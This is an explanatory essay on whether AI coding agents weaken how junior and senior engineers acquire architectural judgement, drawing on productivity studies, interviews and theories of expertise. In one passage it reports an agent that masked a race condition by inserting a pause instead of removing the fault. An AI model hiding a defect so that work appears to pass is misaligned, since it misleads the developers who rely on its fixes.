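# AI coding agents, architectural judgement and the productivity of junior and senior software engineers

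## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and test software on a developer's instructions. Since early 2025 they have taken over a growing share of the programming that engineers used to do by hand. Many engineers worry that if agents do this work, fewer people will learn to judge how a system should be built, a skill they regard as the mark of a senior engineer. They think people acquire this judgement by writing, debugging and maintaining code. This claim is about learning, but much of the evidence cited in discussions of it is about productivity, specifically how much more software developers produce with AI and whether beginners or experienced developers gain more.

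### An architectural decision

Suppose an engineer must decide whether to split a payment system into two services. At present one program charges the customer and records the payment in the company's accounts. The alternative is two programs that run separately and exchange messages over a network. An agent can write either version in an hour, and either may pass all its tests the same afternoon.

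However, the two versions fail differently. A single program with one database can save the record of the charge and the entry in the accounts together, or save neither. With two services, a network fault can leave one saved and the other missing, and if the first service tries again, the same payment may enter the accounts twice. But two services also let two teams change their halves independently, and a crash in the accounting half need not stop customers from paying. Which matters more depends on things the engineer does not yet know, such as how many payments the system will handle in two years and how many people will work on it by then.

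Software architecture is the set of decisions about a system's parts, connections and constraints that are hard to reverse later. Booch, in *Handbook of Software Architecture*, similarly defines it as the significant design decisions, "where significant is measured by the cost of change". Fowler, in *Software Architecture Guide*, quotes the computer scientist Ralph Johnson, who describes these as the decisions "you wish you could get right early in a project". Architectural judgement is the ability to make these decisions well when requirements are incomplete and consequences appear late.

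Even if an agent can rewrite the code in an hour, the decision is often still hard to reverse, because code is only part of the work. By the time the split turns out to be a mistake, two databases hold live payments and other systems depend on the messages between the services. The team has to merge everything without losing a transaction. Agents do make some decisions easier to reverse, and by Booch's measure those decisions become less architectural.

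Segment, Twilio's customer-data business, made a split of this kind and later undid it. Its system passed events from customers' websites and apps to more than a hundred outside destinations, such as Google Analytics. All events waited in one queue, so when one destination went down, retries delayed deliveries to the rest. According to Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018), the team fixed this by giving each destination its own queue and its own service. But each new destination then added another service to test, deploy and monitor, and the services came to use different versions of their shared code. Once there were more than 140 services, three full-time engineers spent most of their time keeping the system running.

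The team then merged the services back into one, which meant building a new queueing system, settling on one version of each of 120 software dependencies and reworking its tests. The merge also had a drawback, since a bug in the code for one destination can now crash the service for all of them. The original split was a reasonable answer to the problem the team had at the time, and its drawbacks were hard to see when there were only a few services. An engineer who had been through such growth before might have asked at the outset how much work a change to the shared code would take with a hundred services.

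Customers do not see poor architecture directly, but Fowler explains that they notice new features arriving more slowly and with more defects. How long these effects take to appear is less certain. Fowler reports that experienced developers expect attention to internal quality to bring benefits within weeks, but adds that nobody can measure this objectively.

### From commit to release, with and without agents

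A software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that preserves earlier versions. A developer makes changes on a branch, a separate version of the code, so that they do not affect anyone else's work. The developer saves these changes in commits, which are sets of related changes that the team can undo. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. Colleagues review the request and may ask for corrections before they merge it. A release is a numbered version of the code packaged for people to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) treat these stages as a production line, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort.

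GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what reviewers can see, including the description, commit history, automated test results and changed lines. In the payment case, all of these could look fine, but reviewers could not tell from the test results whether the split was wise.

AI tools enter this process at different points. Code completion suggests the next lines while the developer types, and the developer still works through the code piece by piece. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first such tool to be widely used. An interactive agent takes a description of a task, searches the code, edits several files, runs tests and corrects its own work while the developer watches and approves. An autonomous agent takes a task, works on it unsupervised and returns a finished change, often as a pull request. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. Demirer and colleagues call the interactive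 kind "sync" and the autonomous kind "async", and they note that products such as Claude Code and Codex can work either way. The difference is therefore largely in how closely the developer supervises, and with an autonomous agent the developer may not see any of the work until the change is complete.

### The claim and its five premises

After observing several teams that rely heavily on agents, Skoczeń argues in *The Frictionless Trap* that agents weaken engineers' understanding of their systems. Skoczeń says this understanding has always been a by-product of years of implementation and debugging, which forced engineers to rebuild the system in their own minds, and that agents remove the friction of that work. The team sees the gain in output at once, but the loss of understanding stays hidden until the system breaks in a way that nobody on the team can explain. A researcher makes the same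 claim in *On the topic of ending uncreating and AI agents*, a post on an Imperial College London website: "without laying bricks yourself, you can be no architect".

Thakur describes learning such a lesson in *Who Will Become a Senior Engineer Now?*. A release failed because of a problem with database changes, and the team discovered that it had deleted the only copy of the previous build. To restore the service, it had to revert the code, rebuild the old version and deploy it. Thakur could have read beforehand that teams should keep old builds, but maintains that reading "would not have created the same judgment".

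These accounts make the claim plausible. The forecast that follows from it, a future shortage of people able to design large systems, depends on five separate premises:

1. Architectural judgement comes from execution experience, meaning time spent writing, debugging, deploying and maintaining code oneself.
2. Agents remove that experience.
3. Other experience does not replace it.
4. Agents will not supply the judgement themselves.
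5. Firms will not correct the loss.

Each premise may hold only in part, and the forecast weakens accordingly.

Senior engineers' own careers are the usual evidence for premise 1. One interviewee in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) advised beginners to err on the side of making messes, because "you learn from creating those messes". But nearly all of today's seniors learned by writing code, since there was hardly any other way to enter the field. They cannot say how their judgement would have developed otherwise. TechTarget warns, without reference to AI, that architects who stop coding may lose touch with current tools, but this concerns keeping judgement up to date more than acquiring it. The premise would be weaker if people who had written little code chose designs that held up for years, or if time spent coding hardly predicted the quality of design choices.

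In Thakur's account, agents remove the steps between describing a task and implementing it. The agent makes the first architectural choice before the developer has formed a view, and debugging becomes a matter of the model responding to error messages. Thakur also distinguishes typing that only takes time from work that creates understanding, and only the loss of the latter supports the claim. Skoczeń concedes that AI may move the learning elsewhere if teams use the time they save for architecture and debugging. Records of working time would count against Premise 2 if they showed that developers with agents do as much diagnosis, deployment and repair as before.

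Programmers have made similar complaints about earlier labour-saving tools. Ayende (2026), in *Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026*, recalls that assembly programmers looked down on C programmers, who in turn looked down on Java programmers, and quotes Plato on the damage that writing does to memory. But Ayende thinks agents are different because they take over "the reasoning itself", whereas earlier tools took over mechanical work such as memory management.

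That depends in part on how people use them. A beginner with an agent could build both versions of the payment system in a day, test them under heavy simulated traffic and study how each one fails. Thakur also expects that juniors could explore larger systems earlier and compare alternative designs. If people trained this way could judge designs without an agent as well as people who learned by coding by hand, premise 3 would be false. But a day of simulated traffic is a poor substitute for experience of a problem like Segment's, which grew out of years of additions.

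Practitioners defend premise 4 mostly with examples of agents' mistakes. Thakur asked for a simple record-keeping application and got one that held all its data in memory, so a restart would erase every record. Russinovich and Hanselman, in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, describe an agent faced with a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. The agent inserted a pause, which hid the fault without removing it. Such examples date quickly because agents are changing fast. The Imperial researcher expects agents to design routine systems on their own, and people and AI to work together on new kinds. Demirer and colleagues go further in their economic model, which assumes that AI can propose designs but a person must choose among them. The premise would fail if agents, given incomplete requirements, made choices that caused teams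 no more trouble in later years than those of experienced engineers. Fewer people might then have architectural judgement without the software necessarily getting worse.

The argument for premise 5 is about incentives. Russinovich and Hanselman think that agents multiply the output of senior engineers but slow down beginners, who cannot yet check what the agent produces. They summarize the temptation this creates as "Hire seniors, automate juniors". A firm that trains a beginner pays now, and a competitor may later hire that person. Experienced reviewers can cover the gap until they leave, and this delay makes the problem worse. But Russinovich and Hanselman also propose a remedy, in which trained mentors would each take on three to five beginners for at least a year. If firms adopted something like this at scale, or kept giving beginners real responsibility for systems, that would be evidence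 against the premise.

### Skill never formed, skill lost, and a system no longer understood

Public debate about agents often confuses different kinds of loss. A developer who has worked with agents from the first day may never learn to design a payment system. This is a failure of skill formation, which means gaining an ability that remains when the tool is gone. An engineer who designed such systems for ten years and now leaves the work to agents may slowly lose the ability, which is skill decay. In *Skill Atrophy*, Osmani compares this engineer to pilots whose manual flying deteriorates because they rely on the autopilot.

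Excellent engineers who have lost none of their skills may also no longer know how their team's payment system works, because agents wrote most of it. The software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, whom Willison (2026) quotes at length, calls this cognitive debt, the gap between what a person or team understands of a system and what they need to understand to change it safely. She points out that it can build up even when the code is easy to read.

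Each loss needs its own test. To study skill formation, researchers can compare beginners who learned with AI to beginners who learned without it, on a task where neither group has AI. To study skill decay, they can follow the same experienced people over time. To study understanding of a system, they can check whether the people in charge of it can explain it, find a fault in it and change it safely. A good result on one of these tests does not imply a good result on another. For example, when nearly all the senior staff left Thakur's first client project, their replacements often asked Thakur, one of the most junior people there, how the product worked.

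The losses can also make each other worse. pickles.news' *What We Lose When Coding Becomes Reviewing* (2026) quotes a research note in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a "paradox of supervision": supervising the model requires the coding skills that heavy use of it may weaken.

Productivity results measure what people produce while using the tool, so they cannot show whether a developer has learned something or just passed the work on. A senior engineer may be much faster with an agent because of judgement acquired years earlier, and a beginner may be just as fast without understanding any of the work. Slowness does not prove learning either, since a developer can spend an afternoon struggling with an agent's muddled output and learn nothing.

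*Beyond the Commit* (2026), an interview study of developers who use AI assistants, treats technical expertise and the sense of owning one's work as factors in their own right. Some developers said that knowing their code well helps them fix faults in live systems faster. A count of what they produced in the month they wrote the code would miss that benefit.

### Who counts as junior, and what a study can show

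Researchers use "junior" and "senior" to refer to years of work, job grade, time at the firm, or familiarity with the code. A developer with fifteen years of experience who joined the company last week is senior by years of work but new to the code. Russinovich and Hanselman write about developers early in their careers, but support their case with employment figures for people aged 22 to 25 and a study of résumés and job postings. Demirer and colleagues sort developers by how active they are on GitHub, which groups an architect who seldom commits code with an occasional hobbyist. Their finding that less active developers gain more from AI therefore does not show that juniors do. The choice of measure can change the experience gradient, which is how AI's effect on productivity varies with a developer's experience.

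A randomised controlled trial assigns the AI tool to people or tasks at random, so a difference in results too large to be chance is an effect of the tool. That effect holds for the people, tasks and period in the trial, and a trial that lasts hours or weeks cannot measure consequences that take years to appear.

An observational study tracks what developers choose to do, so it can cover far more people over much longer periods. Demirer and colleagues, for example, examined more than 100,000 GitHub users. The weakness of such studies is the selection effect, a bias that arises when developers who adopt a tool differ from those who do not, or adopt it just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues reduced this bias by matching each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, but matching cannot rule it out.

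## How engineers acquire architectural judgement

The claim that architectural judgement comes from execution experience assumes that engineers learn from design failures. On this account, an engineer makes a design decision and builds the system, and the design later fails in some way. The engineer traces the failure to its cause, revises the rule of thumb behind the decision, and recognises the same situation when it recurs. The debate about agents depends on which of these steps an engineer has to carry out personally.

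### A payment failure, step by step

Suppose the engineer from the payment example chooses two services, one to charge customers and one to keep the accounts, each with its own database. The engineer follows the rule of thumb that records of money must always agree, and links the databases with a distributed transaction. A coordinating program has both databases prepare a change, and makes it permanent only when both have confirmed that they can. While they wait, the databases lock the affected rows so that no other transaction can change them. One of those rows holds the balance the company owes the shop that made the sale.

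The design passes its tests because the test payments go to hundreds of different shops and rarely need the same row. Then one large shop holds a sale. Each payment locks that shop's balance for about 20 milliseconds, mostly spent waiting for the network, so the system can complete at most 50 payments a second for that shop. When 60 a second arrive, the queue grows by ten every second. After 25 seconds, a new payment waits five seconds, which is when the charging service times out and retries. The retries add to the load, and soon most payments to the shop fail.

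The engineer on call sees many timeouts in the charging service and an accounts database whose processor is almost idle. The engineer tries the obvious fix, adding copies of the accounts service, but nothing improves because the new copies wait for the same row. The engineer then lists the waiting transactions and notices that nearly all of them need one shop's balance. In the old single program, the lock lasted about a millisecond, which allowed a thousand payments a second, so nobody had needed to think about it.

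The engineer repairs the design by taking the balance update out of the distributed transaction. The charging service now saves each charge in its own database together with a message for the accounts. The accounts service processes the messages afterwards and ignores any payment it has already entered, so the accounts run a few seconds behind. The engineer also revises the rule of thumb. Before tying two databases together, the engineer now asks which row every transaction will need, how long each will hold it, and whether the business can tolerate records that disagree for a few seconds. A year later, when a colleague proposes that three services share one counter of unsold concert tickets, the engineer recognises the problem from the diagram.

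A good textbook covers nearly all of this, including how distributed transactions hold locks while they wait and how to fix the problem. Debugging teaches the engineer to connect that explanation to the symptoms. When requests time out while the database is idle, the engineer now suspects a lock. The engineer also has a better sense of how abruptly a system can go from slightly slow to unusable. Debugging also builds knowledge of this particular payment system, which the computer scientist Peter Naur called the programmer's theory of the program, but that knowledge does not transfer to a concert ticket system.

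In this example, the engineer learned mostly by tracing the cause, a step that an agent could take over. The engineer would still have learned the lesson if an agent had written both services. But if the agent had also found the locked row, the engineer would have read one sentence about it, which is roughly what is in the textbook.

### What theories of expertise predict

People who doubt that books can teach architectural judgement often appeal to tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from skills such as cycling, where people keep their balance without being able to say how. They attend to the ride as a whole, and their performance breaks down if they concentrate on the many small movements it relies on. Polanyi finds the same structure in medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students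 cannot use that knowledge until they have practised applying it at the bedside under a teacher.

*Tacit Knowledge*, a London School of Economics discussion of Polanyi's ideas, explains that an apprentice acquires tacit knowledge by watching and copying a master, and so picks up rules that even the master does not know. Polanyi concluded that an art disappears if nobody practises it for a generation.

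On this view, architects who no longer write code would keep their skill for a while, but would stop picking up the small signs that come from handling new tools. They would also have less to show an apprentice. But Polanyi's writing suggests a more hopeful outcome. People feeling their way blindfolded with a stick at first notice it jerking against their hand, and with practice they come to feel the objects at its far end. An architect who worked through an agent for long enough might come to sense a system in a similar way.

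It is also unclear how much architectural knowledge can be written down. LSE distinguishes a weak reading of Polanyi, in which skilled people do not need to spell out their rules, from a strong one, in which nobody could. The payment example fits the weak reading better, since a few paragraphs were enough to state the lesson. *Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture* (Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2010) reports some experimental evidence that, when requirements changed, individuals and teams made more effective decisions if they had a written record of the reasons for the original design.

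The engineer's quick reaction to the ticket counter resembles how experienced fire commanders make decisions. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 commanders, who averaged 23 years in firefighting, about difficult incidents. They examined 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. In over 80% of cases, the commander recognised the situation as typical and took the typical action without considering another. The commander compared options side by side in fewer than 12%. Klein (2008) later wrote that, in this recognition-primed decision model, people use their experience in the form of "a repertoire of patterns".

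In one incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. The officer ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think the officer had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do. The idle database in the payment failure was a similar mismatch.

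Most of these commanders were chiefs or captains, who directed crews and equipment. They kept their judgement by being at the scene. If the same holds in software, architects who stop writing code can keep theirs by helping to respond when systems fail. Those who see only diagrams and status reports would still recognise old patterns but miss the signs of new ones.

The comparison is limited because the commanders had seen hundreds of similar fires, while few engineers split hundreds of payment systems. Three of the incidents came from a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week and was outside the local firefighters' experience. In those incidents, the commanders weighed or invented options at 12 of 22 decision points, compared with 17 of 134 in the others. Large architectural decisions may resemble the pumping station fire more than a house fire. Klein and colleagues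 also studied only how the commanders decided, not whether their decisions were correct.

Architects have more time than fire commanders, and recognition seems to explain less of what they do. *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges* (Dasanayake, Markkula and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with ten people responsible for architecture at three European companies. Nine relied on experience and seven on intuition, but only two said their teams take the first satisfactory option, the approach closest to Klein's model. Five teams checked options against set criteria and three weighed advantages and drawbacks. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) describes an experiment in which five students and four experts designed a program to index a book. The students, rather than the experts, tended to settle for the first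 solution they found, and they also overlooked awkward cases.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson's work on deliberate practice supports the premise less than one might expect. Feitelson summarises deliberate practice as working repeatedly on the things one does badly, with candid feedback from a mentor. Time alone does not produce the skill, though people often cite ten years or 10,000 hours as the minimum, and most people avoid this kind of practice because it is not enjoyable. Ordinary programming at work is rarely deliberate practice. On this theory, architects who gave up coding would lose little as long as they kept practising design with someone willing to criticise it. Engineers might not improve at all by writing familiar code every day.

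The evidence on programmers that Feitelson reviews fits this fairly well. Beginners gain a lot from additional experience, but the gains flatten out after some years. The psychologist Sabine Sonnentag found in a study of professionals that years of experience did not distinguish high performers from mediocre ones. Most experiments in this field use short tasks, though, and a skill that takes decades to develop might not show up in them.

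In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger treat learning as joining in a group's work. Newcomers begin with small but real tasks and gradually take on more central ones. Among the Liberian tailors whom Lave studied, apprentices began with finishing work such as hems and buttons, where mistakes are easy to fix, and learned last to cut the cloth, where a mistake wastes material. On this view, an architect who no longer writes code would keep learning as long as the team still involved them in real decisions and repairs. Beginners are the greater worry, because the small bug fixes they would start with are also easy to hand to an agent.

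The four theories emphasise practice in real situations, and Ericsson adds that practice requires good feedback. None of them singles out writing code as the activity that matters.

### What studies of architects found

Falessi and colleagues write that a person needs significant experience as an "implementationist" (a programmer) to become a good "abstractionist" (an architect). They base this on their observations that architects are usually senior and that their students do not usually find jobs as architects straight after graduating. This is expert opinion, and employers' habits could produce the same pattern even if programming taught nothing about design.

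Davies, in *Architects Must Be Hands On*, likewise holds that an architect should be able to fill any position in the team, from wiring the network to writing tests. Part of the argument is that a team will not trust an architect who does not understand the technology. That may be true, but a trusted architect can still make bad design decisions.

In *What rationales drive architectural decisions?*, Borowa, Lewanczyk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 63 practitioners about how they make design decisions, and then interviewed 13 of them. They recruited participants at a career fair, at an IT conference and through social media. The most common reason for choosing a design was that it made development easy. Over 40% of beginners (less than five years' experience) and over 40% of veterans (15 years or more) gave this reason, compared with 15% of mid-career practitioners. The mid-career group was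 also the least likely to choose something because they already knew it. Interviewees said that beginners keep to familiar solutions because they are cautious, while veterans do so because they are comfortable with them.

Borowa and colleagues conclude that mid-career architects are the most open to new solutions, and recommend including them in teams that work on innovative projects. But that group had only about 13 people, of whom two (15%) mentioned ease of development. If three more had mentioned it, the gap would have almost closed. Most of the 63 participants had less than four years' experience, and all of them reported their own reasons, which may differ from what influenced their decisions. Openness to new solutions is also not the same as good judgement. One interviewee spoke of "resume driven development", in which people choose technologies that will look good on a CV. Another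 described experience as the things that engineers had broken in previous designs, which is close to the proposed mechanism.

For *Let's Go to the Whiteboard (Again)*, de Almeida, Ahmed and van der Hoek (2022) interviewed 27 architects about design meetings, then asked another 46 to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, those surveyed agreed that experienced architects raise unusual cases because they remember their own past mistakes (4.15). They agreed less strongly that novices fail to consider everything a good design requires (3.59). One interviewee said that novices want to discuss code and technology straight away and have trouble seeing the solution as a whole. If so, closeness to code can hinder architectural thinking as well as support it.

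The interviewers also asked what kind of experience is relevant to these meetings. Five architects named having designed earlier architectures, one named many hours of development, and one named having faced failures. The architects may have taken programming for granted, so these counts do not show that it is unimportant. The survey respondents agreed strongly that less experienced people learn more when experienced colleagues are present (4.61), as Lave and Wenger would expect. However, de Almeida and colleagues recorded architects' perceptions and did not test what the novices had learned.

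*Roles and impacts of hands-on software architects in five industrial case studies* (Rehman, Mirakhorli and colleagues, 2018) examined architectural tactics in five large software systems. These tactics are design measures meant to secure qualities such as performance, security or reliability. Architects who implemented them personally tended to introduce fewer bugs than other developers. This is a correlation, and the architects may simply have been better or more experienced programmers. The finding also concerns the quality of the code more than the choice of design. To find out whether coding improves judgement, researchers would have to compare architects who code with architects who do not.

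None of these studies separates the effect of coding from that of years of work. Nine of the ten people whom Dasanayake and colleagues interviewed also developed software, so they had gained design and programming experience together. In an experiment by Arisholm and Sjøberg that Feitelson reviews, undergraduates and junior consultants had trouble maintaining a design that spread control across many parts of a program. Senior consultants and graduate students did better, but the senior consultants generally held higher degrees than the junior ones, so education may explain part of the difference. A convincing test would compare the long-term results of designs by people who had worked for the same number of years and had similar experience of seeing systems through, but had written very different amounts of code.

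### The case against the premise

Alternatively, engineers may learn judgement by living with the consequences of their decisions, and writing code may have mattered mainly because it kept them close to those consequences. To learn from the payment failure, the engineer needed to have made the decision, feel responsible for it and find out why it went wrong. Engineers could still do all of this while agents write every line of code, but their team would have to keep them on call and let them investigate before they ask the agent for the answer.

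The bricklaying comparison that the Imperial College post uses to support the premise is at least as strong an argument against it. People who design buildings do not usually lay bricks. They learn in design studios where teachers criticise their drawings, then work under experienced architects and visit building sites. This training is closer to Ericsson's deliberate practice than most programming jobs are.

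But designers of buildings can also rely on engineers who calculate whether a beam will hold before anyone builds it. Falessi and colleagues point out that software has comparable laws for performance, such as the mathematics of queues, but not for qualities such as how easily people can customise a system or replace its parts. Anyone who had thought to ask could have calculated the limit of 50 payments a second in advance, and experience gave the engineer the habit of asking. Segment's trouble with shared code was much harder to calculate.

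Programmers have also given up hands-on work before. Assembly programmers decided which values to keep in the processor's registers, the small stores it uses for calculation, until compilers took over that task. C programmers release unneeded memory by hand, but in languages such as Java a garbage collector does this automatically. Both tasks taught programmers something about how machines behave, yet many engineers now design large systems without having done either. This history shows that work one generation considers essential training may turn out to be optional for the next. However, nobody measured architectural judgement before and after these changes, so some of it may have been lost.

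A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the program it translates, but an agent has to decide some of what the program does. An agent connecting two services, for example, must decide how often to retry a payment and what to do with one that is half finished, and the wrong choice can charge a customer twice. Ayende's objection that agents take over reasoning applies most clearly to choices like these. Automation also does not make the older knowledge useless. When a garbage collector pauses a busy program at a bad moment, someone has to understand memory well enough to find out why. With compilers and garbage collectors, the profession has managed with a minority of specialists who have that knowledge. It might do the same with agents, provided that enough people still become specialists.

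Another objection is that experience may be a poor way to learn architecture. A fire commander can often see within a minute whether the water is working, but a software architect may wait years for a result, and by then the requirements, the staff and the traffic have all changed. Engineers who change jobs every three years may never learn how their designs turned out, and even those who stay never see how the rejected option would have done.

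The architects in Dasanayake and colleagues' study had few ways to learn that a decision was wrong. None extensively evaluated whether a design met its quality requirements. Three found it difficult to go back to the reasons for earlier decisions, and four saw a risk of missing a better solution. In such conditions, architects can gain confidence faster than skill. The veterans' preference for familiar solutions in Borowa and colleagues' survey could reflect either a good repertoire of patterns or habit.

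This objection is weaker when failures come quickly. Faults under heavy load often appear within days or weeks of a launch, and an engineer can usually trace them to a cause. It is plausible that diagnosing these faults builds judgement about the decisions behind them, and that engineers who leave all the diagnosis to agents will learn less. An engineer meets only a few slow failures like Segment's in a career, with or without agents, and may learn more about them from other companies' accounts of what went wrong than from another decade of writing code.

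## How agents change the daily work of junior and senior engineers

If engineers build judgement largely by diagnosing faults, then the second premise, that agents remove the necessary experience, is true or false depending on who diagnoses faults once a team has agents. Small bugs are a good case to examine because teams have traditionally given them to beginners.

### One bug, before and after agents

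Suppose a shop in New York complains that payments it takes in the evening appear on the next day's statement. Before agents, the team might have given this bug to a junior engineer. The junior would have read the code that produces the statements and found that the system stores payment times in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter. A payment taken at 8 p.m. is therefore stored as 1 a.m. the next day.

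The junior subtracts five hours, and the statement looks right. But a test with a July payment fails, because New York is only four hours behind UTC in summer. The junior asks a colleague, who explains that the customers are in several time zones and that the system keeps each shop's zone in its settings. The second attempt uses that setting. In review, a senior engineer notices that the monthly tax report relies on the same function, so the fix would change totals that shops have already sent to the tax office. The junior moves the correction into the statement code, and the team releases it two days after the complaint.

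The junior now knows how the system handles time and has seen a fix work in January and fail in July. The junior has also begun to learn the system's architecture, having found out from the reviewer's comment that two distant parts depend on the same code.

*Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how agents have changed the way developers fix errors. Developers used to search for answers, read explanations, weigh alternatives and write a fix they could justify. Now they paste the error into an agent and get a working fix in seconds, often without knowing why it works. In the New York case, an agent would probably use the shop's time zone on the first attempt, so nobody would make the July mistake.

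What else the junior misses depends on who gives the agent the task. A junior who gives it the bug and simply approves the fix skips most of the reading and asking, though a reviewer may still bring up the tax report. A junior who has the agent explain the fault and list everything else that uses the function might take only an hour to learn nearly as much as before. If a senior engineer gives the bug to the agent, the junior never hears about it.

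### Work that no longer reaches juniors

Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, found that seniors now often keep the routine coding, initial debugging and documentation they used to pass down, because they can do it with AI. This work therefore no longer reaches beginners, a pattern Yu and Moon call absorption. In March 2026 they interviewed 14 people in South Korea for about 50 minutes each. Six were senior engineers with at least six years in industry. The eight "juniors" were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers.

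A start-up founder said the company had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 with "no impact whatsoever". The founder could not think of anything a junior does better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription. Yet the founder had entered the profession through the same kind of work, as a student who wrote code to order and spent every day debugging and testing.

One senior engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there do and learn much the same as before, except that they now have AI. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that formal training programmes protect beginners' work in such companies. Another senior said that a team at a mid-sized company deliberately sets aside work for newcomers' benefit. Newcomers start with a correction as small as adding a missing full stop, which an agent could do faster, and take it through the pull request, review and release.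 Later they have to find a problem themselves and try to solve it.

Yu and Moon also ask why neither side corrects the problem. Seniors have years of experience that let them check what AI produces, so the arrangement works for them. The founder said the next generation will not be in that position, and concluded, "Therefore, we are fine." Another senior wanted to hire people with hands-on experience but acknowledged that juniors have fewer chances to get it.

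The students noticed the loss but felt unable to act on it. One tried to do assignments without AI, but gave up because classmates who used ChatGPT were getting nearly perfect scores. This student got the same grade in two similar courses, but felt they had learned much less in the one with assignments that AI could complete.

The evidence for absorption at work comes from the six seniors, since the students could describe only university and internships. The study included no junior engineers in permanent jobs, although the argument is mainly about them. The founder's report of "no impact" covers less than a year, which is too soon for a shortage of experienced engineers to appear.

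Interviews on this scale can reveal how something happens, such as how competition for grades can push a student into using AI against their own judgement, which employment statistics would not show. But they cannot show how common a pattern is, and Yu and Moon recruited people through their own contacts. Even in a random sample, one exception among six would be compatible with a true share of exceptions from under 1% to over 60%. The interviews also cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a weak market for junior engineers.

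### Who decides, the engineer or the agent

The ten juniors in *From Junior to Senior* were employed and had up to a year of full-time experience. The researchers gave them 30 minutes to repair an unfamiliar web application using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The application froze without an error message and contained three separate bugs. Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none. Ten seniors, with at least five years of full-time work and at least one year in a senior role, described their own habits, and five of them also reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

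In familiar code, juniors and seniors both said that they gave the agent small tasks and checked the results. In unfamiliar code, seniors said that they made the design decisions themselves and asked the agent narrow questions, such as which path a request takes through the program. Some juniors trusted the agent more than themselves, while others rejected every large change it proposed. One junior compared working with agents to "free-falling". Several said that they would have relied on AI less if they had had more time.

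This comparison is uneven because the researchers watched the juniors work under a time limit but only heard the seniors describe their work. Under the same limit, seniors might have relied on the agent just as heavily. Some of the seniors doubted that the distinction between juniors and seniors matters much. One thought titles less important than "smartness and passion", and another said that some seniors direct AI less well than juniors who started their careers with it.

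Familiarity with the code may matter more than seniority in how engineers use agents. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of experience use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks they chose themselves. Nine worked within their own field and carefully reviewed every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and, despite having five to nine years of experience, let the agent lead the implementation. They did not necessarily read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and tested what the program did.

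Eleven of the 13 developers were building something new, and all 11 controlled the design by planning it themselves or revising the agent's plan. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, and half mentioned determining the requirements and design themselves. None said agents could replace human decision-making.

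These developers were still making decisions that require architectural judgement. But they may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching, and the researchers deliberately recruited survey respondents who were interested in AI tools. The observations date from August to October 2025, and developers may supervise today's more capable agents less closely. Everyone in the study had at least three years of professional experience, so it cannot show whether beginners get to make such decisions.

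Agents can also reduce the time a newcomer spends getting to know a system. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers work on existing code with either GitHub Copilot's agent or its chat assistant. The agent reduced average completion time by 61.7% but did not significantly improve correctness. The developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision, so they probably spent less of their time working out how the code fitted together.

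### Less searching, tracing and asking

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people who program with AI, 33 of them software engineers, how far 26 statements applied to them with and without it. The answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

| Activity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
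| Searching documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| Stepping through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| Talking through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| Reviewing other developers' code | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| Breaking a large problem into parts | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| Having control over design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

The respondents fix bugs about as much as before, but with less searching, tracing and discussion. This fits the second premise fairly well. Respondents with at least five years of programming experience reported larger changes than those with less. However, 12 of the 14 less experienced respondents had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little to compare their current work with.

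The scores are impressions, and people can misjudge how their work has changed. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of code-editor records from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote much more code and deleted much more. But when the researchers surveyed 62 professionals who used AI, most saw little change in their work apart from higher productivity. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed professional engineers over time, found only a modest shift towards checking code.

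*From Junior to Senior* suggests why juniors ask colleagues less often. Some use AI for basic questions because the seniors are busy, and one junior's mentor recommended ChatGPT for any further questions. But another junior still asked people why the team had made a decision, because the reason was often "sitting in someone's head". In the New York case, an agent could find the time-zone setting by itself, but perhaps only a colleague would know that shops had already filed their tax reports. One senior complained that junior engineers now report that something is broken without suggesting a cause.

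In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 9,427 pull requests that agents had produced in open-source projects by August 2025. They ranked developers by the share of their project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, then classed the top fifth as "core" and the rest as "peripheral". Peripheral developers used agents about equally for bugs, new features, documentation and tests. Core developers focused more on tests and documentation, which made up 42.7% of their accepted pull requests.

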